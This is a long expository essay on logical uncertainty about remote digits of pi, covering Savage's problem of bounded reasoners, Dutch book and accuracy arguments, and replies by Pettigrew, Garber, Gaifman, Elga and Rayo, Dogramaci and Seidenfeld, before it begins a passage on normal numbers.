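# Digits of Pi, Normal Numbers and the Beliefs of a Bounded Reasoner

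## The question Savage asked about a remote digit of pi

Pi, the ratio of a circle's circumference to its diameter, has a decimal expansion that begins 3.14159 and never ends or settles into a repeating cycle. The definition of pi determines every digit, so chance plays no part in whether, say, the 87,653rd is a 7. Most people who have never seen that digit would still treat the ten possibilities as equally likely if they had to bet. Probability theory, number theory and epistemology (the study of knowledge and reasonable belief) all bear on whether they are right to do so and what could justify the figure of one in ten.

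In May 1967, the American statistician L. J. Savage opened a panel on personal probability at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in Chicago. He had built much of the theory, and he used his talk to go through the difficulties in it that he could not resolve. The published version, *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (Savage, 1967), considers a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, this person would have to compute the digit, which would be "wasteful if the cost of computation were more than the prize involved" (quoted in Hacking, 1988, *Slightly more realistic personal probability*). Savage asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for the cost of thinking, or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He suspected paradox but said he could not demonstrate it.

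The trouble arises because the theory's postulates imply that people should act on the logical consequences of everything they know, a requirement philosophers call logical omniscience. Anyone who knows what pi is knows enough to determine all its digits, so by the theory's standard they should be certain of every one. No human or computer meets this requirement, because both are bounded reasoners, with too little time and memory to draw every consequence of what they know.

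### Credence as a price

Savage's theory starts from a person's choices. Suppose someone clearly prefers a prize to the status quo and can choose between winning it if it rains tomorrow and winning it if a certain horse loses. If they pick the rain, they show that they consider rain more probable than the horse's defeat. Savage used a handful of postulates about such preferences to derive a single set of numbers, one for each event. A more probable event gets a higher number, the numbers of two mutually exclusive events add up to the number for "one or the other", and the event that covers every possibility gets 1.

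Money makes these numbers easy to read. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and it equals the price in dollars at which a person would buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, use the same reading for beliefs about mathematics: a probability of 50% means that a share in the claim changes hands at 50 cents. A person with a credence of 0.1 in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" will therefore pay up to 10 cents for the ticket, and will sell it for 10 cents or more. (The stakes have to be small enough that one dollar matters about as much to the person as the next.)

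Savage meant the theory as a check that people could run on their own decisions. Suppose someone offers to sell ten tickets on the 87,653rd digit of pi, one for each possible value, at 9 cents each, and the ticket with the correct value pays $1. A customer who buys all ten pays 90 cents and collects $1 whatever the digit is. The seller is certain to lose 10 cents, and could have worked this out knowing only that one of the ten values must be right. Credences are coherent when they obey the axioms of probability, so that no set of bets priced at those credences guarantees a loss.

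### A coin toss and a computation

To show what is strange about the digit, Garrabrant and colleagues describe a computer with an input wire and an output wire. An observer who knows exactly which program the computer runs can still be unsure of the output for either of two reasons. The input may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or the program may compute whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, which the observer has not calculated.

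Uncertainty about the coin is empirical, so somebody has to look at the coin to resolve it, however long the observer thinks. Uncertainty about the digit is logical, which means that it concerns what follows from things the observer already knows. The observer can resolve it by thinking, and looking at the world only makes the thinking faster. *Logical Uncertainty*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning, describes it as uncertainty about computations. Most practical cases mix the two. An engineer who wonders whether a bridge will hold may be unsure both how strong the steel is and what the equations imply for a given strength.

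Savage had noticed the oddity before he gave his talk. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), the second edition of a 1954 book, lists seven things a person might be uncertain about, from whether a particular egg is rotten, through the temperature in Chicago, to the whole history of the universe. Savage calls the sixth, the complete decimal expansion of pi, "a little anomalous", because a person could in principle find out anything about it by thinking hard enough. For example, a circle of radius 1 has area pi and fits inside a square of area 4, so pi is less than 4, and refinements of the same method yield pi to any accuracy.

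In a footnote a page earlier, Savage concludes that a person whose behaviour is logical "cannot be uncertain about decidable mathematical propositions", which are those that some finite procedure would settle. He takes this as a reason to doubt that anyone could turn the mathematician George Pólya's ideas about the probability of conjectures into a truly formal theory, though he notes that Bruno de Finetti, the Italian founder of the personal view of probability, was more hopeful. A later addition to the footnote cites Hacking's paper as an argument that a formal theory might allow for mathematical uncertainty after all. The same book therefore treats the digits of pi both as an ordinary object of uncertainty, like eggs, and as something a rational person cannot be uncertain about.

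### What computing the digit is worth

A small calculation shows how much force Savage's complaint has. Suppose a bookmaker charges 10 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and the customer's credence that it is a 7 is 0.1. Buying without computing the digit has an expected gain of zero, since a 0.1 chance of gaining 90 cents balances a 0.9 chance of losing 10. Someone who computes the digit first will buy only if it is a 7, and so has a 0.1 chance of gaining 90 cents and a 0.9 chance of breaking even. Computing the digit is therefore worth 0.1 × 90 = 9 cents. If the time, trouble and electricity it takes are worth more than that, it is sensible not to compute it.

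Changing the ticket price does not raise the value of computing. At 30 cents, a customer with a credence of 0.1 would never buy without computing, and computing first is worth 0.1 × 70 = 7 cents. At 5 cents, buying without computing already has an expected profit of 5 cents, and computing first raises it to 0.1 × 95 = 9.5 cents, a gain of only 4.5. When the price equals the customer's credence *p*, computing is worth *p*(1 − *p*) dollars, which is largest when *p* is one half. A 50-cent ticket on whether the digit is odd would therefore justify spending up to 25 cents on the computation. (If the bookmaker also buys tickets at the posted price, the customer can profit from either answer, and computing is worth twice as much whenever the price equals *p*.) The value of computing is proportional to the stakes, so with a $1 million prize and a $100,000 ticket it is $90,000, and refusing to compute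 starts to look lazy.

This arithmetic starts from a credence of 0.1, but a person who complied fully with Savage's theory would already have a credence of 0 or 1. In both cases *p*(1 − *p*) is zero, so computing the digit is worth nothing to that person because there is nothing left to learn. The theory therefore cannot represent the bettor's actual choice between paying for the answer and doing without it, which is a worse fault than giving expensive advice.

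Including the cost of computation in the theory creates a new difficulty. 園 (2001), *サヴェジ氏が指摘している個人的確率に関する幾つかの難点について* (roughly, "On some difficulties with personal probability that Mr Savage points out"), a Japanese commentary on the 1967 paper, describes a regress. To decide whether to think about the digit, the bettor must consider what the thinking would cost, but considering that cost is also thinking and has its own cost, and so on. Worse, a bettor who insisted on knowing the exact cost of the computation might have to go through it step by step, and would then already know the digit when deciding whether to compute it.

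This is a real obstacle to a theory that requires exact costs, and it may be the kind of paradox that Savage had in mind. It is less serious for a person settling an actual bet, because a rough bound will usually do. *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* (Yee and Kondo 2016) describes a 2013 computation of that many digits, which took 94 days and about 60 tebibytes of disk space (a tebibyte is roughly a trillion bytes). A 9-cent gain clearly does not justify such a run, even if the exact cost of the electricity is unknown. It remains unclear which rule a reasoner should use to decide when to stop estimating, and why following that rule counts as rational.

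### Digits within reach and out of reach

How a person should bet on a digit of pi depends on how hard the digit is to find, which varies with its position and with what the person has at hand. A person can recall or look up some digits. Anyone who remembers 3.14159 knows that the third decimal is a 1, and would be foolish to pay 10 cents for a ticket on 7. In this case it is reasonable to require people to know the consequences of what they know, because working them out takes almost no effort.

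Other digits can be computed with enough work, and Savage's example concerns these. The bettor has a method and can weigh a rough estimate of the work against the value of the answer. Which digits belong to this group has changed a great deal. In 1853 the English schoolmaster William Shanks sent to the printer a book that gave pi to 607 decimal places, which was further than anyone had written it before, according to *The Afterlife of Pi* (Samora, 2026). The 87,653rd digit was far beyond what he could compute. A laptop with suitable software now finds it in well under a second, but a person without a laptop could do little better than Shanks.

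Some digits of pi are too remote for anyone to compute. The usual example is the googolth, at position 10<sup>100</sup>. It lies about 10<sup>87</sup> times further out than the last digit Yee and Kondo computed, and a written list of the digits before it would need more entries than the observable universe has atoms. Some formulas can produce a chosen digit without the earlier ones, but none makes it feasible to compute the googolth. A bettor therefore can't follow advice to work out the answer first, and can only decide what price to name.

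Even so, the googolth digit is less mysterious than an unsolved conjecture can be. Hacking separates Savage's case, in which people know an algorithm that requires too much computation to use, from cases in which they know no algorithm for telling whether a hypothesis follows from the evidence. He then suggests a further division, according to whether the algorithm is unknown to everyone or only to the person who has to decide. Every digit of pi belongs to the first kind of case, because a known algorithm can compute it. LessWrong's entry notes that a finite amount of computation would completely remove the uncertainty about the googolth digit, though the amount is absurdly large.

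### Why pi, and what needs an answer

Savage thought that the pi example understated how impractical it is for people to know their own minds, and he also offered the case of a ten-word telegram. The number of possible telegrams is finite, and the sender can rule out most of them at once, yet after the sender's best efforts a friend may still suggest an obvious improvement. This is a good example of limited thinking but a poor one for studying probability, because the best telegram depends on the sender's tastes, which may be vague, and no calculation would show whether the sender or the friend was right.

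A question about a digit of pi is exact and has the same answer for everybody. No known pattern lets a person guess a distant digit from its position, so bettors who have not done the computation have little to go on and are all in much the same position. The difficulty also rises by small steps, from digits that schoolchildren recite to digits that no machine will ever print, while the form of the question stays the same. Other mathematical uncertainties are much less tidy. Garrabrant and colleagues recall that when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, they felt tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. It is hard even to begin to say how much they should have raised it, whereas for the digit of pi there is at least a definite number to argue for or against.

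The number raises two problems. The first is whether a credence in "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" may lie strictly between 0 and 1. There is a short argument from the probability axioms that it may not. The views Savage called objectivistic tie probability to repeatable events, such as tosses of a penny, and on these views a single proposition has a probability of 0 or 1, or none. But a person who cannot compute the digit may still have to name a price, and $0 and $1 both look like terrible prices.

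If an intermediate credence is permissible, the other problem is why it should be one in ten. Avoiding a sure loss on the ten tickets does not require this. A person who prices the 9 at 91 cents and each other digit at 1 cent has prices that add up to $1, so nobody can profit from that person simply by buying or selling the full set. Garrabrant and colleagues say they would be suspicious of a reasoner who was almost sure, for no reason, that the googolth digit was a 9, and most people would agree. They credit Savage's 1967 paper with the principle that a reasoner should match its credence to the rate at which similar claims are true. But Savage's remark about pi contains no such figure, and his theory lets two reasonable people with the same evidence hold different credences.

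The obvious defence of one in ten is that each digit turns up about a tenth of the time. This holds for the digits computed so far, but nobody has proved that it holds in the long run, which is part of what it would mean for pi to be normal. Even with a proof, a frequency over infinitely many digits would not by itself determine what probability to give a claim about one of them. Garrabrant and colleagues try to close this gap with an algorithm for assigning credences, which settle near 10% for late digits if those digits are hard enough to predict.

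## Can a credence between 0 and 1 be rational here?

The sixth decimal of pi is a 2. Someone who remembers only 3.14159 does not know this, and a credence of 0.1 in each of the ten digits looks like a sensible response. A short argument concludes that it is irrational. The argument applies equally to the 87,653rd digit and the googolth, but the sixth makes the losses easy to check. It has three premises:

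1. The digit has the same value in every possible state of the world. States can differ over the weather or a coin toss, but in all of them the sixth decimal of pi is a 2.
2. A coherent credence is an expectation over states. Give each state a weight, so that the weights add up to 1; the credence in a claim is the total weight of the states in which it is true.
3. A rational person's credences are coherent.

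"The sixth decimal is a 2" is true in every state, so its total weight is 1 however a person spreads the weights. "The sixth decimal is a 7" is true in no state, so its total weight is 0. A rational person therefore cannot give either claim a credence of 0.1.

The second premise rests on a theorem by de Finetti, which *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane, 2019) presents as a game. A Bookie announces a price *P* for some quantity *X*, and a Gambler then chooses a stake *a*, positive or negative. The Bookie receives *a*(*X* − *P*), so the Bookie buys when *a* is positive and sells when it is negative. The prices are incoherent if the Gambler can choose stakes that make the Bookie lose at least some fixed amount in every state. De Finetti proved that the prices are coherent exactly when they are all expectations under a single probability distribution.

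Suppose the Bookie prices "the sixth decimal of pi is a 2" at 0.1. The Gambler sets *a* = −1, which means buying one ticket for 10 cents. The ticket pays $1 in every state, so the Bookie's result is −1 × (1 − 0.1), a loss of 90 cents. The Gambler can also sell the Bookie tickets on the other nine digits at 10 cents each. Those tickets never pay, so the Bookie loses another 90 cents. Although the ten prices add up to $1, the Bookie loses $1.80 in every state.

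The philosopher James Joyce makes a parallel argument based on accuracy instead of money. One way to measure the error of a credence is to square its distance from the truth, counting a true claim as 1 and a false one as 0. A credence of 0.1 in "the sixth decimal is a 2" then has an error of 0.81 in every state, while a credence of 1 has no error in any. A person with a credence of 0.1 has therefore passed over an alternative that was bound to be more accurate.

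The seller who offers all ten tickets at 9 cents each can foresee a loss without knowing the digit, but the Bookie who sells the ticket on 2 for 10 cents has to work out the digit to foresee one. The Gambler also has to know the digit to choose the right side of the bet. The loss in this second case is sure only relative to a list of possible states that already excludes every wrong value of pi. Several replies to the argument start from that list.

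### Possibilities a person has not ruled out

Ian Hacking, in a paper printed directly after Savage's in 1967, rejected the first premise. He proposed that the states that matter for a person's bets include any the person has not yet ruled out, even those that logic rules out. Pettigrew develops this into a full theory in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020). He begins by asking which states should count when we call a choice irrational because another would have done better in all of them.

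Pettigrew thinks that to be rational is to do as well as one can from one's own limited perspective. The worlds that count in judging a choice are therefore the "personally possible" ones, those that the person has not ruled out by observation, testimony, reasoning or any other mental activity. If only the actual world counted, anyone whose choice turned out badly would be irrational, which confuses the rational choice with the one that happens to be best. Counting only the worlds that are really possible is still too strict. Stokely Carmichael and Kwame Ture were the same man, so there is no possible world in which one was a protégé of the activist Ella Baker and the other was not, but a person who has never learned that they were the same man can rationally bet as if there were. Pettigrew thinks that, in the same way, a person can rationally treat a logical impossibility as possible until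 they have ruled it out.

His rule, Personal Probabilism, keeps the second premise and changes the worlds. A person's credences must be a weighted average of the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false) at the personally possible worlds. Someone who knows only that the sixth decimal is one of the ten digits may therefore assign the digits any non-negative credences that add up to 1. If a calculation then shows that pi lies between 3.141590 and 3.141595, this rules out 5 to 9, and a person who started with 0.1 for each digit should move to 0.2 for each of the remaining five. Once tighter bounds leave only 2, the person must be certain of it.

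The requirements on a person's credences grow as the person works out more logical relations. Consider three claims: the digit is a 7, the digit is an 8, and the digit is a 7 or an 8. A person who has not noticed how the claims are related cannot rule out any of the eight combinations of truth values, so any three credences between 0 and 1 are allowed. Once the person sees that the third claim is true exactly when at least one of the others is, its credence must be at least as high as each of theirs and no higher than their sum. Once the person also sees that the digit cannot be both a 7 and an 8, the third credence must equal the sum of the other two.

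Pettigrew also works out how credences should change as a person reasons. In one of his examples, a person gives credence 1/4 to claim A, 2/3 to claim B and 3/4 to "A or B". These credences fit weights of 2/12 on both being true, 1/12 on A alone, 6/12 on B alone and 3/12 on neither. If the person then works out that A and B cannot both be true, the first weight is removed and the others keep their proportions, so the credences become 1/10, 3/5 and 7/10. A person who plans to update in a way that no such set of weights can reproduce is open to a series of bets, some before the reasoning and some after, that together lose money at every personally possible world.

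The British statistician I. J. Good called probabilities that change through thinking alone "dynamic". A chess player who looks two moves further ahead, for example, may revise the odds of winning although nothing on the board has changed. The term also fits the probabilities of a bettor computing pi, but it does not specify which rules they should obey while the thinking is unfinished. One answer, based on personal possibilities, is that thinking rules out worlds and the bettor's credences are coherent at every moment relative to the worlds that remain.

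Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, doubts that a theory of this kind requires anything of anyone. His target is a closely related proposal by Robbie Williams, in which a world counts for a person if, for that person, it might be actual. A logic student can follow a correct proof, accept all its premises and still say that the conclusion might be false. A world where the conclusion is false then still counts for the student, who breaks no rule by withholding certainty. Similarly, someone who gives rain a chance of one half, snow a chance of one half and "rain or snow" only three quarters seems to break the rule, until we describe them as thinking that it might do both. Dogramaci thinks such a description is always available, so nobody ever breaks the rule.

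Pettigrew answers that there may be no claim that everyone must be certain of, but each person may still have to be certain of some claims. He has taught logic for years and has proved many times that if *p* implies *q*, then not-*q* implies not-*p*. He has therefore ruled out every world in which this fails, and he would be irrational if some mental malfunction left him with a credence of 0.5 in it. The reply works as long as ruling out the worlds where a claim fails differs from ceasing to doubt the claim. Pettigrew says that it does, but he deliberately leaves open how people rule worlds out, so the strictness of the rule depends on an account he doesn't give. This matters less for digits of pi, because running a trusted program to the end clearly rules out nine of the ten possible values.

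Another worry is that the theory rewards laziness, since a person who never reasons never rules anything out. Hacking had already seen that a different result of Good's answers this worry. Good proved that someone who chooses by expected benefit never expects to do worse by receiving free information before a decision, and expects to do better if the information might change the choice. If the information isn't free, they should acquire it whenever the expected gain exceeds the cost. For someone offered a 10-cent ticket, for example, computing a digit is worth 9 cents, so they should compute it if doing so costs less than that.

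Pettigrew adds a version of the theorem for accuracy. Under squared error, a person with credence *p* in a claim expects an error of *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², or *p*(1 − *p*). For a credence of 0.1 that is 0.09, and a reliable computation reduces it to zero. The theorem also explains why some ignorance looks worse than other ignorance. A logician who doubts a law after deriving it a hundred times could remove the doubt with almost no effort, whereas a first-year student would need to work through the derivation.

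### When every step is obvious

Daniel Garber and Haim Gaifman tried to relax the standard theory by limiting which logical connections a reasoner has to respect. Garber's 1983 proposal came from a puzzle about Einstein. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly more than Newton's theory allows. Einstein was already certain of this extra shift, but he became more confident in his own theory of gravity when he found that it entailed the shift. Credences in only the theory and the shift can't represent what he learned, because he already gave no weight to the theory being true without the shift. Garber therefore added "the theory entails the shift" as a separate sentence with its own credence, and allowed the reasoner to ignore the sentence's internal structure.

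"The sixth decimal of pi is a 2" can be treated the same way. The reasoner must still handle "and", "or" and "not" correctly, so the credences in the ten sentences, one for each possible digit, must add up to 1 once the reasoner is certain that exactly one of them is true. But these rules don't take account of the arithmetic within each sentence, so a credence of 0.1 is coherent.

Gaifman's 2004 proposal instead limits the sentences over which the reasoner has credences. These sentences form a local algebra, and the credences must respect only the logical connections available within it. Two logically equivalent sentences can get different credences if nothing within the reasoner's reach shows that they are equivalent. If the algebra contains the ten sentences about the digit but not the calculation that decides between them, the proposal allows a credence of 0.1 in each.

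Seidenfeld and colleagues object that both limits fall in the wrong place, because a real person's ignorance need not follow either boundary. An example of Pettigrew's illustrates the complaint against Garber. A student who has just learned to draw up truth tables meets the formula "if (if (if *p* then *q*) then *p*) then *p*", known as Peirce's law. A four-row table proves that it is true in every case, but surely the student may be less than certain before filling in the rows. Garber's reasoner must be certain at once, since the formula contains only sentences and connectives, yet may doubt the simplest sum. Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that neither proposal includes a theory of decision, so a bettor who adopted either one would still not know what to do with the numbers.

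A rule that holds people to obvious entailments and excuses them from the rest cannot work if each person has a single set of credences, as Elga and Rayo (2021) show in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*. A person respects an entailment by being at least as confident of the conclusion as of the premise. In a chain of sentences where each obviously entails the next, a person who respects every link is at least as confident of the last sentence as of the first, even if the first does not obviously entail the last. The computation of a digit of pi is such a chain, made up of additions, multiplications and carries that a child could check one by one. Anyone who is certain of the starting point and respects every step is therefore already certain of the digit.

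### Information that a person has but cannot reach

Elga and Rayo respond by giving up the assumption that a person has only one set of credences. In their example, two people try to complete a six-letter English word that ends in MT. Both know how to spell "dreamt", but only one of them thinks of it. The other can use that knowledge to write an essay or to answer whether "dreamt" ends in MT, but not to fill in the blanks. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table that gives, for each kind of situation, a coherent set of credences that guides the person's choices in it.

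Each row takes account of the obvious connections among the sentences the person is attending to at the time. Thinking consists in moving attention from one group of sentences to another, and each move adds a batch of logical information to the other rows. For example, Moriarty offers Watson a bet that costs £5 and pays £100 if a long sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a disguised contradiction, but Watson may at first think it has a fair chance of being true, because he is attending only to the whole. He then goes through its parts, and when he has put together what he learned from each, his credence is zero and he declines the bet.

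The same approach handles a case much like Savage's. Moriarty threatens to explode a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. Looking at the note is plainly reasonable, but the standard theory gives it no value, just as it gives none to computing the digit. Including a row in which Watson is uncertain of the answer makes looking worthwhile, and a similar row would make it worthwhile for a bettor to look up a digit of pi.

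Each row is coherent over ordinary possible worlds, so Elga and Rayo need a way to give a necessary truth a credence below 1. They include worlds in which words such as "and" and "or" work differently, so that a sentence that is in fact a logical truth is false there. Critics can object that this makes Watson uncertain about language, when he should be uncertain about logic. Elga and Rayo reply that what a person believes depends on the whole table and need not match any one row. They work out the details only for "and", "or" and "not", and even there the model can demand too much, because it rules out mistakes most people would forgive. Dogramaci pointed out that a card player who gives an ace 4/52, a heart 13/52 and the ace of hearts 1/52 must, if attending to the first two, immediately give "an ace or a heart" 16/52.

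Schwarz, in *Logical omniscience*, goes further in the same direction. He points out that "credence" is a theorist's term, and that we infer people's middling credences in mathematical truths from what we observe, such as their saying "I don't know the 12th digit of pi" or making poor moves at chess. Such remarks can mislead. Someone out walking in a T-shirt may say they don't know whether it is above 50 degrees Fahrenheit when they know how warm it is and are unsure only about the scale.

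Schwarz argues that in the hard cases the person already has all the relevant information but fails to put it together. In his example, he blunders in a chess game and allows checkmate in two moves. A friend could explain the threat by listing moves he already knew to be legal, so the explanation would contain nothing new to him. Schwarz finds it unhelpful to say that he gave some credence to an impossible world in which his move was safe. That world might be one where the opponent's bishop could not move, or one where the bishop's move was no threat. No such answer seems right to him, and none captures his failure to use what he knew.

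This is a serious objection to impossible worlds as a description of a person's thinking. It matters less for Pettigrew's use of them, because he takes no position on what the worlds are and asks only that each one settle whether every claim the person has priced is true. A list of ten possible digits does that, even if nobody can imagine in detail a world where the sixth decimal of pi is a 7. Schwarz is not satisfied with fragments either, because he knows of no fragment model that explains why a chess player can often combine two or three facts but not seven or eight. He suspects that the explanation lies in how people store and retrieve information, which may be too untidy for any simple theory of credence. That would explain why a person who knows a formula for pi can't name the digit, but it would not settle what that person should charge for a ticket.

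### Certainty as an ideal

One response accepts the argument's conclusion but restricts it to ideal reasoners. Declan Smithies holds that rationality requires people to be omniscient and infallible about logic, though not about empirical matters. According to Dogramaci, the case for this view is that the logical facts themselves justify everyone in believing every logical truth, and that an ideally rational person believes whatever they have justification to believe. If the requirement extends to what follows from the definition of pi, an ideal bettor would price each of the ten tickets at $0 or $1. Human bettors fall short of this ideal, just as even a world chess champion falls short of perfect play.

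David Christensen defends the ideal of logical omniscience with the example of two hikers. Kelly is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub is in danger, and that she is near a grizzly cub, but not that she is in danger. Cherry is also confident that anyone near a cub is in danger, but not that she is near one. Neither is confident that she is in danger, but only Kelly has made a mistake in reasoning. Christensen argues that if we corrected every mistake like Kelly's, we would be logically omniscient.

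Dogramaci thinks this conclusion comes too quickly, and distinguishes two meanings of "ideal". In the first, a theorist ignores limits of memory and time for convenience, as a physicist ignores friction, but this convenience is no evidence that the results hold for real people. In the second, an ideal person is one who never breaks a norm of rationality. The conclusion would then need a norm that requires people to calculate everything, and Dogramaci sees none. An ideally quick and thorough counter of jellybeans would know the number in every jar, but nobody is obliged to be like that.

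He explains Kelly's mistake with an idea from Gilbert Harman. People should not clutter their minds with consequences that don't matter to them, but they must accept a simple or recognised consequence of what they know if they are, or ought to be, interested in it. Kelly ought to care whether she is in danger, but most people have no reason to care about the 87,653rd digit of pi. Belief also differs from chess, because a chess player has to move at every turn, whereas a believer can often form no opinion.

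That last reply is weaker in Savage's example, because a person who has to risk money on the digit is interested in it and cannot avoid naming a price. Dogramaci therefore needs a further condition, which he gets by modifying Hacking's rules so that they depend on what a person is in a position to know. He assumes that nobody is in a position to know a remote consequence without a proof. A bettor who has considered the ten possible digits can know that exactly one of them is right, so the ten credences must add up to 1. The bettor must be certain about a particular digit only when they have evidence that puts them in a position to know it, such as the result of a calculation.

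Dogramaci also argues that the basic norms are norms for reasoning. Under these norms, people should revise one credence based on what they know about their other credences, and a rule about how credences should fit together at a single moment follows from them. This account suits the digit of pi, where the bettor's situation changes with each step of the computation.

Pettigrew's theory leads to a compromise with Smithies. A being with unlimited time, memory and processing power gives up nothing by reasoning, so by Good's theorem it should do all possible reasoning. It would still have to give something up to gather evidence about the world, so it need not know every empirical fact. Smithies's ideal therefore holds for that being, but the reason it holds does not apply to a bounded reasoner, who gives something up with each step.

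### Degrees of incoherence

Seidenfeld and colleagues, who had already discussed the question in a 2012 article, accept all of the original argument except the assumption that incoherence is always equally bad. They group the replies to Savage into three strategies. Garber, Gaifman and Hacking change the set of states or sentences that a coherent person must take into account. (De Finetti himself relaxed one such demand by not requiring a person who prices two claims to also set a price for both being true.) Hacking's version lets the person decide what is possible, and Seidenfeld and colleagues ask what then remains of the old difference between coherent and incoherent prices. Pettigrew's later theory gives a partial answer, because a person who has ruled out a world must accept the consequences of doing so.

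Another strategy uses Good's idea of the Statistician's Stooge, an assistant who sees all the data and passes on only what the Statistician has asked for. Seidenfeld and colleagues show how this might work for a digit of pi. A square inscribed in a circle of radius *r* has area 2*r*², by Pythagoras's theorem, and the circle has area π*r*², so a point chosen at random in the circle falls in the square with probability 2/π.

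A statistician who knows only that pi begins 3.14159 can calculate that this probability begins 0.6366, but not whether the next digit is 1 or 2. If someone offers her a bet on the random point at a price of 0.63662, she does not know whether it is favourable, fair or unfavourable. Because she is uncertain about pi, she does not know her own credence in an ordinary chance event. Uncertainty about digits therefore affects more than bets on mathematics.

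The Stooge now takes a circle of radius √2, so that the corners of the square are at (±1, ±1), and draws random points in it. For each point he tells the Statistician only whether it fell inside a certain region, without telling her what the region is. She starts by treating every proportion of points in the region, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. In the example the Stooge draws 10<sup>16</sup> points and finds a proportion of 0.63661977236. She can then be more than 99.9% sure that the true proportion lies between 0.63661971 and 0.63661990. The Stooge knows that the true proportion is 2/π, so those limits put pi between 3.141592 and 3.141593. He reports that her probability is at least 99.9% that the sixth decimal of pi is a 2.

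The Statistician's probabilities are all coherent because she does not know that the unknown proportion is a mathematical constant. Once she learns what the region is, the proportion equals 2/π in every state, and her uncertainty about it becomes incoherent. The method therefore works only if she refuses evidence that her assistant has, which violates the usual principle that people should use all available evidence. Seidenfeld and colleagues add that it is unclear how, in general, to find a random quantity that represents exactly what a person does and doesn't know about pi. The method is also very slow, because its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of points, so each further decimal takes about a hundred times as many points.

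Seidenfeld and colleagues themselves propose admitting that such credences are incoherent and measuring by how much. Rounding a coherent set of prices can make it incoherent, but rounding to ten decimal places is a much smaller fault than rounding to two. Their measure divides the loss that a Gambler can guarantee by the amount of money at risk. The seller of ten tickets at 9 cents each is sure to lose 10 cents. The seller could lose at most 91 cents on any one ticket, or $9.10 over the ten, so the rate of loss is 0.1/9.1, about 1%. At 5 cents a ticket, the rate is 0.5/9.5, about 5%.

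This measure fails for a single digit. Someone who sells a ticket on 2 for 10 cents loses 90 cents in every state, and someone who sells it for 99 cents loses 1 cent in every state. In both cases the sure loss is also the largest possible loss, so the rate is 100%. Seidenfeld and colleagues therefore use a neutral measure, which divides the sure loss by the size of the stake. For a quantity with the constant value *c* and a price *P*, the degree of incoherence is |*c* − *P*|. A price of 0.1 on "the sixth decimal is a 2" is incoherent to degree 0.9, and a price of 0.99 to degree 0.01.

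Calculation can lower a person's degree of incoherence. Seidenfeld and colleagues show that an incoherent person can still benefit from updating by Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising probabilities in light of data. If the Statistician knows all along that the region is the square, her starting credences about 2/π are incoherent. But if she treats those credences as coherent and updates them on the random points, then with probability 1 they converge to the true value and her degree of incoherence about 2/π goes to zero. Computing therefore improves her credences in a clear sense, without requiring her to hide anything from herself.

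The measure is less useful to someone who has to name a price before computing. The bettor cannot find |*c* − *P*| without knowing *c*, and minimizing its expected value leads to bad prices. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.1 that the digit is a 7 and considers charging *x*. The expected degree of incoherence is 0.1(1 − *x*) + 0.9*x*, or 0.1 + 0.8*x*, which is smallest when *x* is zero. The same reasoning applies to every digit, and someone who gives away all ten tickets is sure to lose $1. Seidenfeld and colleagues do not suggest using the measure in this way. The squared error from the accuracy argument avoids this problem, because 0.1(1 − *x*)² + 0.9*x*² is smallest when *x* is 0.1, but that is just the credence the person started with.

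### Ten cents on every digit

Imagine two people who know that a remote digit of pi is one of the digits 0 to 9 but have no practical way to compute it. Each sells a ticket for every possible digit, which pays $1 if that digit is correct. One person prices every ticket at 10 cents. The other, for no reason, charges 91 cents for the 9 and 1 cent for each of the others.

| View | 10 cents on every digit | 91 cents on the 9, 1 cent on each other digit |
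|---|---|---|
| Hacking, Pettigrew | Permitted | Permitted |
| Garber, Gaifman | Permitted | Permitted |
| Dogramaci | Permitted | No norm he states forbids it |
| Elga and Rayo | Permitted until thinking supplies the answer | Permitted until thinking supplies the answer |
| Seidenfeld and colleagues | Incoherent, to degree 0.9 on the true digit | Incoherent, to degree 0.09 on the true digit if it is a 9, otherwise 0.99 |
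| Smithies | Short of the ideal | Short of the ideal |

Schwarz offers no rule for prices, but one of his examples fits the first person well. He says he is more confident that the 12th digit of pi is greater than 3 than that it is smaller. Six digits are greater than 3 and three are smaller, so a credence of 0.1 in each digit gives a credence of 0.6 that the 12th digit is greater than 3 and 0.3 that it is smaller.

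None of these views requires the first person's prices or rules out the second person's for favouring the 9. Good's probabilities do not either, since a rule for changing credences by thinking leaves the starting credences open. The obvious remedy is to add the principle that a person should treat possibilities alike when nothing distinguishes them. This gives a 7 a credence of one in ten if the possibilities are the ten digits, but one half if they are "a 7" and "not a 7", so the principle needs a reason to prefer the first list. The frequencies of the digits might supply that reason, if each digit does take up a tenth of the places.

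## Normal numbers and what is proved about pi, e and the square root of 2

The digit 7 takes up a tenth of the places in pi if its share of the first *N* decimals approaches 1/10 as *N* grows without limit. A number is simply normal in base 10 if all ten digits behave this way, and simply normal in base *b* if each of the *b* possible digits has a limiting frequency of 1/*b*. A simply normal number can still have an obvious pattern. For example, 0.01234567890123456789…, which repeats the same ten digits forever, is simply normal in base 10 and equals the fraction 13,717,421/1,111,111,111.

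Normality is a stronger condition because it also covers blocks of consecutive digits. A number is normal in base *b* if every block of *k* digits has a limiting frequency of *b*<sup>−*k*</sup>, for every length *k*. In base 10 this means, as in *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026), that each digit takes up 10% of the places, each pair from 00 to 99 takes up 1%, and so on. The repeating number fails this condition for pairs, since 01 begins at one place in ten and 00 never occurs. No fraction is normal in any base, because its digits eventually repeat and most long blocks never appear. (Usage varies. *Asymptotic mean of digits of the Q_s-representation of the fractional part* (2026) applies the phrase "normal on the base *s*" to numbers whose single digits balance, and so counts repeating expansions like this one.)

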